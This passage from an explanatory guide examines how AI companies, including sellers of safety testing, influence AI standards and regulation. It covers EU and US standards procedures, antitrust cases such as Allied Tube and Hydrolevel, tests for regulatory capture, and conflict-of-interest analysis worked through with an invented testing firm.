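In the EU, the Commission chooses which subjects the standards must cover. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. A company cannot remove a subject such as cybersecurity from the list, but its employees can help decide how much testing is enough.

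National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. A multinational company can have employees in several national delegations, so a list that shows only countries won't show how many of its employees are taking part. Organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can take part and comment but have no vote on the final text. They also have far fewer people to send to meetings that go on for years.

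The standards fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish them. Small groups of experts could complete the most delayed drafts, and a text that passed the first national vote could be published without a second. These measures save months, but they also give the members of the small groups more influence and remove a late opportunity to object. Tracing a company's influence on these standards should therefore begin with who was in the drafting group and who employed them. The Commission still has to assess each standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

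The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted differently, by independent experts whom the AI Office appointed as chairs. The AI Act allows the office to invite developers to help draw up such codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Nearly a thousand participants could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Since nobody voted, a company's influence depended on the quality of its comments and on its access to the chairs.

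Safety companies had money at stake in the details. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, including one for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. A loose definition of a proper search would save developers money on outside tests, while a strict one would create more paid work for evaluators. Comments on this exception from either group deserve the same scepticism.

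### Openness, balance and appeal in the United States

*OMB Circular A-119*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is one of two documents that set most of the American rules. It tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. To count as a consensus body, an organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests, fair procedures, a way to appeal and a genuine effort to resolve objections. The circular says no single interest should dominate, but it sets no numerical limit. It binds agencies, not companies, so a firm that writes its own standard and offers it directly to buyers, as AIUC did, need not meet these conditions, though an agency that adopted the standard would have more to explain.

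The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that accredits the country's standards developers, goes further in its *Essential Requirements*. Anyone directly and materially affected by a standard must be able to take part, and fees must not shut people out. A committee must consider each objection and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. Participants can appeal if the procedure was unfair.

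ANSI's test of balance sorts committee members into interest categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or more than half on other committees. ANSI also forbids domination by any category, person or organisation, but a standards developer has to investigate domination only if an affected party complains in writing.

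The one-third limit can fail when members of one category depend on members of another. Suppose a 24-member committee writing a safety standard for AI agents gives 8 seats to developers and 7 to companies that sell safety testing, and splits the other 9 between academics and buyers of AI. No category exceeds the limit of 8 seats. But if the 7 testing companies earn most of their income from the 8 developers, 15 of the 24 members (62.5 per cent) have reason to keep the developers content.

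The usual threshold for approval is two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. With all 24 members voting, a text needs 16 votes, so the group of 15 falls one short. If two of the other members are absent or abstain, 15 votes out of 22 are enough. Blocking a text takes fewer votes. The 8 developers can do it if one seller joins them, but not alone, because the other 16 members make up exactly two-thirds.

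These sums hold only if sellers vote with their customers, and often they will not. Compulsory outside testing, for example, would bring sellers work and cost developers money. Letting each developer choose its own tester would suit both developers, who would keep control, and established sellers, who would keep their customers. The balance of a committee therefore depends on the clause under discussion as well as on who the members are.

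A committee can deal with much of the problem by defining its categories by income and ownership. It could put any firm that earns more than, say, a quarter of its revenue from developers in the developers' category. In the example, the combined category would then have 15 members and a limit of 8. The committee would have to give 7 of the category's votes to members from other categories or grow to 45 members. The 7 who lost their votes could still attend and explain what they know about testing.

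Interested parties belong on standards committees. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2011) argues that their participation is ethical and valuable to society when the interests are evenly balanced and everyone discloses their interests and works in good faith. In two American cases, committees with respectable procedures stopped meeting those conditions.

### How steel companies packed a vote

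The first case is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court decision. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, published the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopted the code into law with little or no change, and many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit in 1980 and proposed that the next edition allow it too. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

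Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and sales agents and agreed to fill the meeting with their own voters. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel group paid more than $100,000 for memberships, registration and expenses. Its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

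Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them. A right of appeal gives little help when the rules allow the manipulation. Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule of the association, but found that it had "subverted" the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples.

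The jury also found that Allied acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. The association nevertheless allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987.

Such mixed motives are likely in AI safety. A company that sells monitoring software may sincerely believe that unmonitored agents are dangerous, and it may be right. Its sincerity would not excuse filling a committee with people it had paid to attend. A standards body can guard against this by requiring members to join well before they vote, limiting how many votes a company and its affiliates hold, and asking who paid for each member's attendance.

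### How a competitor obtained an interpretation

The dispute in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982, began after the standard was finished. The society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a short time delay, which stopped bubbles and surges in the water from cutting off the fuel unnecessarily. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won a major customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

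John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Hardin avoided showing the reply to the full subcommittee by treating it as an "unofficial communication". An ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery.

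According to the reply, a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court later noted that this did not follow from the code. A device with a time delay could still cut off the fuel in time if the installer placed it high enough. McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME's committee answered that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, had suggested. After the Wall Street Journal described Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

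Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. A trial court ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeals court found errors in the calculation and sent the award back to be recalculated. The case ended with a payment of $4.75 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six justices held that a standards body is liable for an antitrust violation by someone who appears to act with its authority, even if the body did not approve the act and gained nothing from it. They reasoned that customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. Making liability depend on ASME's approval would have given it a reason not to monitor the people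 acting in its name. ASME was liable even though it was a non-profit.

Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, feared that standard-setting bodies would stop answering questions about their codes. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a potentially crippling penalty. Rather than stop answering, ASME began to publish its written questions and interpretations so that competitors could see them and errors could come to light.

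Two details are useful for judging safety companies today. First, Hardin's employer, an insurer, belonged to the conglomerate ITT, which bought the manufacturer McDonnell & Miller within a year of the letter. A committee that records interests only when a member joins will miss a change like that. Second, a 1973 internal recommendation that McDonnell & Miller keep James on praised his skill in persuading code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products, called this "a planned strategy" and linked it to a market share of more than 70 per cent.

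AI standards will need much interpretation, because terms such as "adequate testing" and "independent" leave so much open. A standards body should publish every interpretation it issues, name the people who drafted it and exclude anyone who works for a competitor of the affected company from the drafting.

### What antitrust law permits

American law gives companies wide freedom to lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, a company that seeks a law is immune from antitrust liability for the harm that law does to competition. The immunity covers even deceptive publicity campaigns. A seller of AI tests may therefore lobby Congress, alone or with other sellers, to make testing compulsory.

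Allied Tube claimed the same immunity, arguing that so many governments adopted the electrical code that the association resembled a legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and some of its voters had a financial interest in keeping competitors out. A company with such an interest that helps a private association of market participants set a standard is not immune from liability for the harm the standard does in the market, apart from any government's adoption of it. The court called the case "close to the line" and did not set out general rules of liability.

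According to the same opinion, Allied could safely have lobbied state and local governments, run advertisements, or argued its case before the association with accurate scientific evidence. The court distinguished persuading an independent decision-maker from controlling the decision. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling would expose people who write useful safety codes to lawsuits whenever a code harmed a competitor. Courts reduce that danger by weighing a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. The Hydrolevel ruling also left open whether an honest interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds could bring liability.

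In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages. A body that follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the antitrust authorities can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The limit does not cover the companies that take part.

The law that applies to a company's influence on a draft standard can therefore change as the draft moves from a government agency to a private committee. When the Frontier Model Forum writes to NIST about a draft, it is petitioning a government. If NIST passes the draft to a private committee, employees of the Forum's member companies may vote on it there, and antitrust law applies to how they use those votes. If they joined several testing companies to exclude a rival's method without a technical reason, the rival could have a claim much like Indian Head's.

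However, antitrust law is a poor safeguard against weak standards because it protects competition. The people who sue are usually excluded competitors or customers who have lost money. If developers and testers agreed on a standard weak enough for every company to meet, no competitor would lose a sale, and the members of the public at risk would probably have no antitrust claim.

### The 2026 suit over slowing AI

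A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 tests how far AI developers may coordinate on safety without government involvement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public.

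On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies across the industry to slow down and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman supported federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

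The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This follows the distinction in the Allied Tube case between petitioning a government and making a private arrangement. Another passage in that opinion could hurt the developers. As one example of conduct that a political aim should not excuse, the court gave an agreement among competitors to limit output in order to "spur legislative action".

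A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on how to test for a particular danger would be easier to defend than one to progress more slowly, because it restricts competition less and buyers benefit from knowing the results.

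The developers' best defence may be that they made no agreement. Each company is free to slow down by itself, and several executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything. The subscribers need to show that there was a commitment and that it made the service they paid for worse. Both will be difficult if the evidence is mainly public posts.

The result matters to safety companies because somebody would have to check an agreed slowdown. An evaluator hired to confirm that each developer had kept to a limit on training might see itself as a neutral inspector, but a European case suggests it could still be fined for helping a cartel. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and handled sales data for a cartel of chemical companies, even though it sold no chemicals itself. An evaluator offered such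 work should ask whether a government has authorised the arrangement, and should not pass one developer's plans to another.

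## Judge how much influence a company had

Critics and companies both tend to confuse presence, access, influence and capture. A company is present if its employees sit on a committee or it has submitted a comment. It has access if it can talk to the people who write the text, which matters most when others cannot. It has influence if the text differs from what the drafters would have written without it. Capture is a lasting shift of regulation towards an industry's interests that the industry sought and that harms the public.

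| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A member list, an author list or a filed comment | A company's own statement that it "helped shape" a standard |
| Access | Meeting records, invitations, a list of who saw early drafts | A committee seat that the company rarely used |
| Influence | A change that followed the company's request and that other causes do not explain | A final text that matches the company's comment |
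| Capture | Repeated changes that harm the public, with proof that the industry sought them and helped cause them | A rule from which the industry profits |

Robust Intelligence employed two of the four people who wrote the 2024 edition of NIST's report on attacks against AI systems. That proves the company had presence and access, and its employees almost certainly influenced some of the wording. But a charge of capture would also need evidence that the report served the public less well as a result, and the author list provides none.

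### What a count of members can show

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives a widely reported count of company employees in European AI standardisation. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, looked for members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. It searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

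The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on where the missing people worked. The Observatory's corporate total also includes consultants, partly because they do not have to say publicly who pays them. Without them, corporations account for 38% of the people it found. News reports can easily omit these limits. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) refers to "the 143 members taking part", as if they were the whole committee.

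Better figures are hard to get because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. Their code of conduct commits people at meetings not to reveal who else attended or whom they work for. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the same code as one place where the standards bodies commit to transparency. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of these standards after the Observatory complained, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

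Even a full membership list would show little about who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position its members have agreed, but can influence how they reach it. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries who made very similar arguments turned out to have the same line manager. That account is anonymous, but it is better evidence of influence than the 55% figure because it describes what employees did.

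The count is even less useful for judging the influence of safety companies. The total of 54 people includes two from DEKRA, a German company that sells testing and certification. It also includes employees of companies that would have to pay for such services, and the two groups may want opposite things.

The Observatory's criticism of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is mainly about unequal access, since other participants could not attend the developers' workshops with the chairs. The Observatory expected developers to do most of the work on the code, but it wrote this in January 2025, six months before the Commission published the final version. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a later criticism that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. If so, the text moved in the direction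 that many developers wanted, but showing that developers caused this would require connecting the changes to what they asked for.

### The tests for capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry typically acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. He was mainly concerned with established companies that use licences and similar rules to keep out competitors. To find a policy's real purpose, he advised looking at who gains, who loses and by how much, on the principle, stated in a later note, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

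Judging capture by who benefits from a rule makes capture too easy to find. A law that requires outside tests of AI models benefits companies that sell tests. Those companies would benefit just as much if a legislature had passed the law after a disaster, without hearing from any of them. The economist Roger Noll objected that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

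*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard. Someone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Because the book's definition requires the shift to happen "consistently or repeatedly", one bad clause is not enough to establish capture.

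The first step is difficult in AI policy because people disagree about what regulation is for. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 17 interviews to name its goals and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. The AI Act can serve this purpose in the EU. Where no such law exists, the accuser has to state and defend a view of the public interest.

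Intent is often the hardest part to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, which has to be checked against the commission's decisions. The evidence in the Hydrolevel case is much better, because witnesses and documents established who wrote the misleading letter about the boiler code, why they wrote it, and how it affected a competitor. But the letter concerned a single interpretation of the code, so the case does not show that the code as a whole was captured.

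Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Their standard suits a public accusation. An official deciding whether to make committee members disclose their clients needs much less evidence, because disclosure is a small burden and a real risk is enough to justify it.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry has made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. The distinction matters because Stigler and many later economists took evidence of capture as a reason to deregulate. An industry can also capture a regulator to weaken the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A testing standard that every model passes would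 be an example, and might suit both developers and the testers they already employ.

A safety company that sells tests could push for more testing than the public needs. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they allow that other groups, such as unions or activists who value safety more than the public does, could also capture a regulation. Sellers of tests fit this broader definition. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the extra tests cost more than they were worth, not just that someone profited from them.

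### A failed attempt in Europe

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, shows how to apply the tests. JTC 21, the European committee, needed a standard for the quality management that the AI Act requires. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to fill that role. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the matching European project.

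The AI Act is the benchmark for the public interest here, and it covers risks that products pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, deals with risks to the organisations that use it. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company could have weighed people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. Adopting the standard unchanged would therefore have moved the rules away from the Act's purpose.

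JTC 21's members instead agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and write the rest themselves. The companies had presence, access and a well-placed editor, but still did not get the outcome they reportedly wanted. They had some influence, since the international text became the starting point. The argument also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but their suspicions are not enough to establish intent.

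### Why a matching request proves little

Suppose a company asks NIST to drop a requirement and the next draft omits it. The company may have persuaded NIST, but NIST may already have decided to drop it, or ten other organisations may have asked for the same thing. Companies also tend to ask for changes they expect to get, which makes them look more persuasive than they are. A search for matching requests can also understate influence, because it would miss a company that supplied the wording of the first draft and so had no reason to comment on it later.

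Rules also change a great deal without any visible request. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 sets of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They used AI to split the rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match 70,075 public comments to them. They compared 12,243 proposed obligations with the final text. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of those that fewer or none had addressed.

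When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same set of rules, they could not distinguish the effect of comments from chance. The agency revised similar shares of the obligations that commenters opposed (62%) and supported (68%). Most of the revised obligations had no matching comment, but commenters may still have requested some of those changes. The sample included only 1,634 comments that arrived as attachments, and many organisations submit comments that way, so it left out a lot of corporate submissions.

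Even a mention in the agency's published reply is weak evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments so that the rule will survive in court. But earlier work by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from businesses, unlike those from others, changed final rules. A match between a company's comment and the final text is therefore a good reason to investigate further.

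### Trace one change at a time

A better method is to trace one requirement through every draft and compare each change with the dated submissions. Suppose the first draft of a standard for AI agents requires an outside test once a year. On 3 March, a company that sells monitoring software asks the committee to require continuous monitoring instead, and the 1 June draft makes that change.

The first step is to compare the dates. If the committee's January minutes already mention continuous monitoring, the company probably did not cause the change. If they do not, the next step is to read every other comment on that clause. The company's influence looks small if a consumer group and several universities made the same request. It looks much larger if nobody else did and the new draft repeats an unusual phrase from the company's letter.

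Counting the requests that failed also helps. A company that publicises the two requests it won, out of forty, can seem more influential than it was. The count should include other commenters' requests too, because a committee that accepts half of everyone's suggestions is not favouring anyone.

The next step is to identify who lost. In this example, companies that sell annual tests lose work, and small developers may have to pay for software they did not want. If they objected and the committee gave a technical reason for overruling them, a reviewer can check that reason. If the committee gave none, the reviewer should ask the drafters whose idea the change was and whether anything else happened that spring, such as a new law or a serious accident.

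All this could show that the company influenced the standard, but it would not establish capture. Continuous monitoring may protect people better than a yearly test, and if so, the company profited from improving the standard.

The same approach will work for the Frontier Model Forum's letter to NIST of September 2025. Many specialists would on their own suggest separate guidance for general-purpose models, so an appendix on the subject would be weak evidence of the Forum's influence. A definition of marginal risk that compared each new model with rival models already on sale would be much stronger evidence, especially if no one outside the industry had asked for it.

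The method works only where there is a written record. It misses phone calls and requirements that officials never proposed because they expected the industry to fight them. Interviews can reveal some of what it misses.

### What the studies of AI policy measured

Wei and colleagues used interviews for that reason. In January and February 2024, they spoke to experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can affect policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss and how they frame them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9.

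These figures show which channels a small group of informed people considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The study is now dated, because it came before the American testing agreements with developers and the EU's code of practice.

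Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence how people talk and think about AI, or ways of getting round existing law. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

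Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. An executive who tells a reporter that rules stifle innovation may count as an instance, whether or not any official listened. Their list of 249 instances can help a journalist decide where to look, but the instances would not pass Carpenter and Moss's tests. The researchers also campaign on the issue, calling on the public to treat capture as an emergency, and a summary of their work offers ways to resist it. Like Corporate Europe Observatory, they publish enough of their method for a reader to judge the count separately from the campaigning.

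Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. Businesses cited less evidence than any group except individuals. Comments from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is some evidence against the theory that companies achieve capture by overwhelming officials with technical material. Just 38 organisations, of several kinds, made 55% of the self-citations.

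This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it does not show that their comments had little effect. A company can describe its own tests without citing anything, and former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments affected the final regulations, because many of the proposals had not led to one.

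### Expertise without a vote or a pen

The best argument for letting companies take part is that rules written without them may not work. For example, an official who had never tested an AI model might require developers to test the version they sell to customers. Because that version has safeguards, the test would measure what the model refuses to do rather than what it can do. This is why developers often give models with reduced or removed safeguards to NIST's testing centre.

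Although Wei and colleagues worry about capture, they call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. The Commission also defended the number of company experts in JTC 21 by saying that the standards are highly technical. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, observes that the technology companies that supply officials with expertise have interests of their own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

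One reply is that officials can treat a company's knowledge as testimony. A court hears expert witnesses but doesn't let them join the jury or write the judgment. Similarly, a company could explain how a test fails, hand over its data and answer questions from competitors, while people with no commercial stake in the standard write it and vote on it.

The reply is convincing about votes, because a vote gives a company power over the result without giving the committee any information that the company could not have provided beforehand. The case for letting companies draft the text is stronger. Some mistakes become visible only when someone tries to write an exact requirement, and officials who know little about a subject may not think to ask the right question. Companies can catch many of these mistakes by commenting on successive drafts, but someone independent must be able to judge the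 comments. If an agency has no such person, its staff will end up copying the most confidently written submission, and the company that sent it will in effect have written the standard.

The EU's code of practice shows that independent experts can write a code while companies give testimony. It also shows that companies can gain privileged access when they testify without other participants present to challenge them. A public record of what each company said would solve much of that problem.

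Testifying does not make companies more open. The experts who worried about control over information described developers that withheld facts about their models and training data. A legal duty to answer questions could oblige developers to share those facts, but a seat on a committee would not.

Another argument for letting companies keep their votes is that they may ignore a voluntary standard they had no part in approving. This risk is real, but it largely disappears once a law or a major customer requires companies to follow the standard.

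## Find the conflicts of interest

An official can look for conflicts of interest on the day a partnership begins, because a conflict exists before anyone acts on it. A journalist or rival company can do the same search with fewer documents.

### Five steps

1. Name the duty. Write down what the government or the public relies on the firm to do, such as measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A firm that argues its own case in an open consultation has no such duty.
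2. List the interests. A firm's interests include its products, customers, owners, donors and the work it hopes to win. Its staff may have shares, job prospects or family ties.
3. Ask which outcomes would affect each interest. For every decision the firm can influence, work out what it would gain or lose under each likely answer. If the answer makes no difference to an interest, cross that interest off.
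4. Estimate the size. A rough figure is usually enough to separate a trivial interest from a serious one.
5. Decide who must know. The answer depends on who relies on the firm's work and who could act on the information.

Officials can follow *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services. The subpart tells contracting officers to look for conflicts first in the government's own files and in readily available sources such as trade journals and business registers.

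*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) lists six factors that make a conflict of interest more or less severe. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long or close, and the person has a lot of discretion. The harm is greater when the duty is important, the consequences spread widely and nobody independent reviews the decision. An evaluator that decides whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" has far more discretion than one that runs a fixed test with published scoring. Thompson also advises comparing a payment with the recipient's usual income. A $200,000 contract matters much more to a non-profit with ten employees than to Cisco.

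Thompson asks "who should disclose what to whom". A contracting officer needs the names of a firm's customers and the amounts they pay. Members of a standards committee need to know which clauses would affect a colleague's income. Readers of a published evaluation should know who paid for it and whether the developer is the evaluator's customer. Disclosure does little for people who have no alternative, and Thompson warns that patients may trust a doctor more after the doctor discloses a conflict.

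A firm with confidential contracts can disclose them to one official. Under an older American rule for health research, quoted in the Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, researchers disclosed relevant financial interests, including those of a spouse and dependent children, to an official at their institution. If the official found a conflict that could significantly affect the research, the institution had to tell the funder before spending the money.

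### What one clause is worth to an invented firm

Suppose a company that sells tests for AI agents earns $12 million a year, 60% of it from two developers. One of its employees sits on a committee writing a standard that a legislature plans to make compulsory. A draft clause would require 40 companies to buy an annual test at $250,000 each. The employee's duty is to advise the committee on which tests would find dangerous behaviour.

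The clause would create a market of $10 million a year, and its wording determines who can compete for it. One version requires testers to have three years' experience with a particular kind of automated attack, which only this firm and two others have. If the three shared the market equally, each would earn $3.3 million a year. A neutral version admits any tester that can find faults planted in a trial model. Twelve firms could do that, and an equal share would be $0.8 million a year. The narrow wording is worth $2.5 million a year more to the firm than the neutral wording, or 21% of its current revenue.

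The formula is the size of the market multiplied by (1/*n* − 1/*m*), where *n* is the number of firms that qualify under the narrow wording and *m* is the number that qualify under the neutral wording. Here that is $10 million × (1/3 − 1/12), or $2.5 million. The formula assumes that firms have equal shares, which they rarely do, so it makes sense to vary the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Narrow wording | Neutral wording | Difference |
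|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.3m | $0.8m | $2.5m |
| Only 10 companies must buy the test | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m |
| Neutral wording admits only four firms | $3.3m | $2.5m | $0.8m |
| Competition among twelve firms cuts the price to $150,000 | $3.3m | $0.5m | $2.8m |
| The firm wins half of the narrow market and a fifth of the neutral one | $5.0m | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Each test costs $200,000 to run, and the figures show profit | $0.7m | $0.2m | $0.5m |

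Even the smallest of these differences matters to a company of this size. If the narrow wording would bring the firm an extra $0.5 million in profit each year for five years, a one-in-ten chance of getting it is worth $250,000, which might pay for a specialist to spend a year on the committee. The chair's most useful question is how many firms could supply the test under each version, because the answer greatly changes the result and is fairly easy to find.

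The firm's existing customers give it a second interest. The two developers pay it $7.2 million a year, an average of $3.6 million each. Suppose the committee also sets the test's pass mark. A strict pass mark could delay the developers' products, and if one of them left in protest, the firm would lose more than it could gain from the narrow wording. The firm therefore has reason to want few competitors and an easy test. Someone who knew only that it sold tests might expect it to argue for a strict test.

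On the other hand, the new market could make the firm more independent. If it earned the extra $3.3 million from other companies, the two developers' share of its revenue would fall from 60% to 47%.

None of this shows that the narrow wording is wrong, because the other nine firms might miss dangerous behaviour. The committee needs to hear whether they would from somebody with no money at stake, and it could also give all twelve firms the same trial model.

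### Three organisational conflicts in US procurement law

US procurement law recognises three kinds of organisational conflict: biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity. The Department of Defense traces them to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision by what is now the Government Accountability Office, which hears bidders' complaints. In that case, a firm that helped evaluate bids for a military health contract had the same parent company as a subcontractor of the winning bidder.

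The current regulation describes these conflicts but doesn't use all three names. A rule proposed in January 2025, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025), defines each one.

A firm has a **biased ground rules** conflict when its work on one government contract may have influenced the requirements or selection criteria for another that it could win. For example, an agency might pay a testing company to write its requirements for testing AI assistants. The company owns a library of a million recorded attacks, specifies that suppliers must own one of that size, and then bids for the work. It has a conflict even if it sincerely believes that a good test needs such a library.

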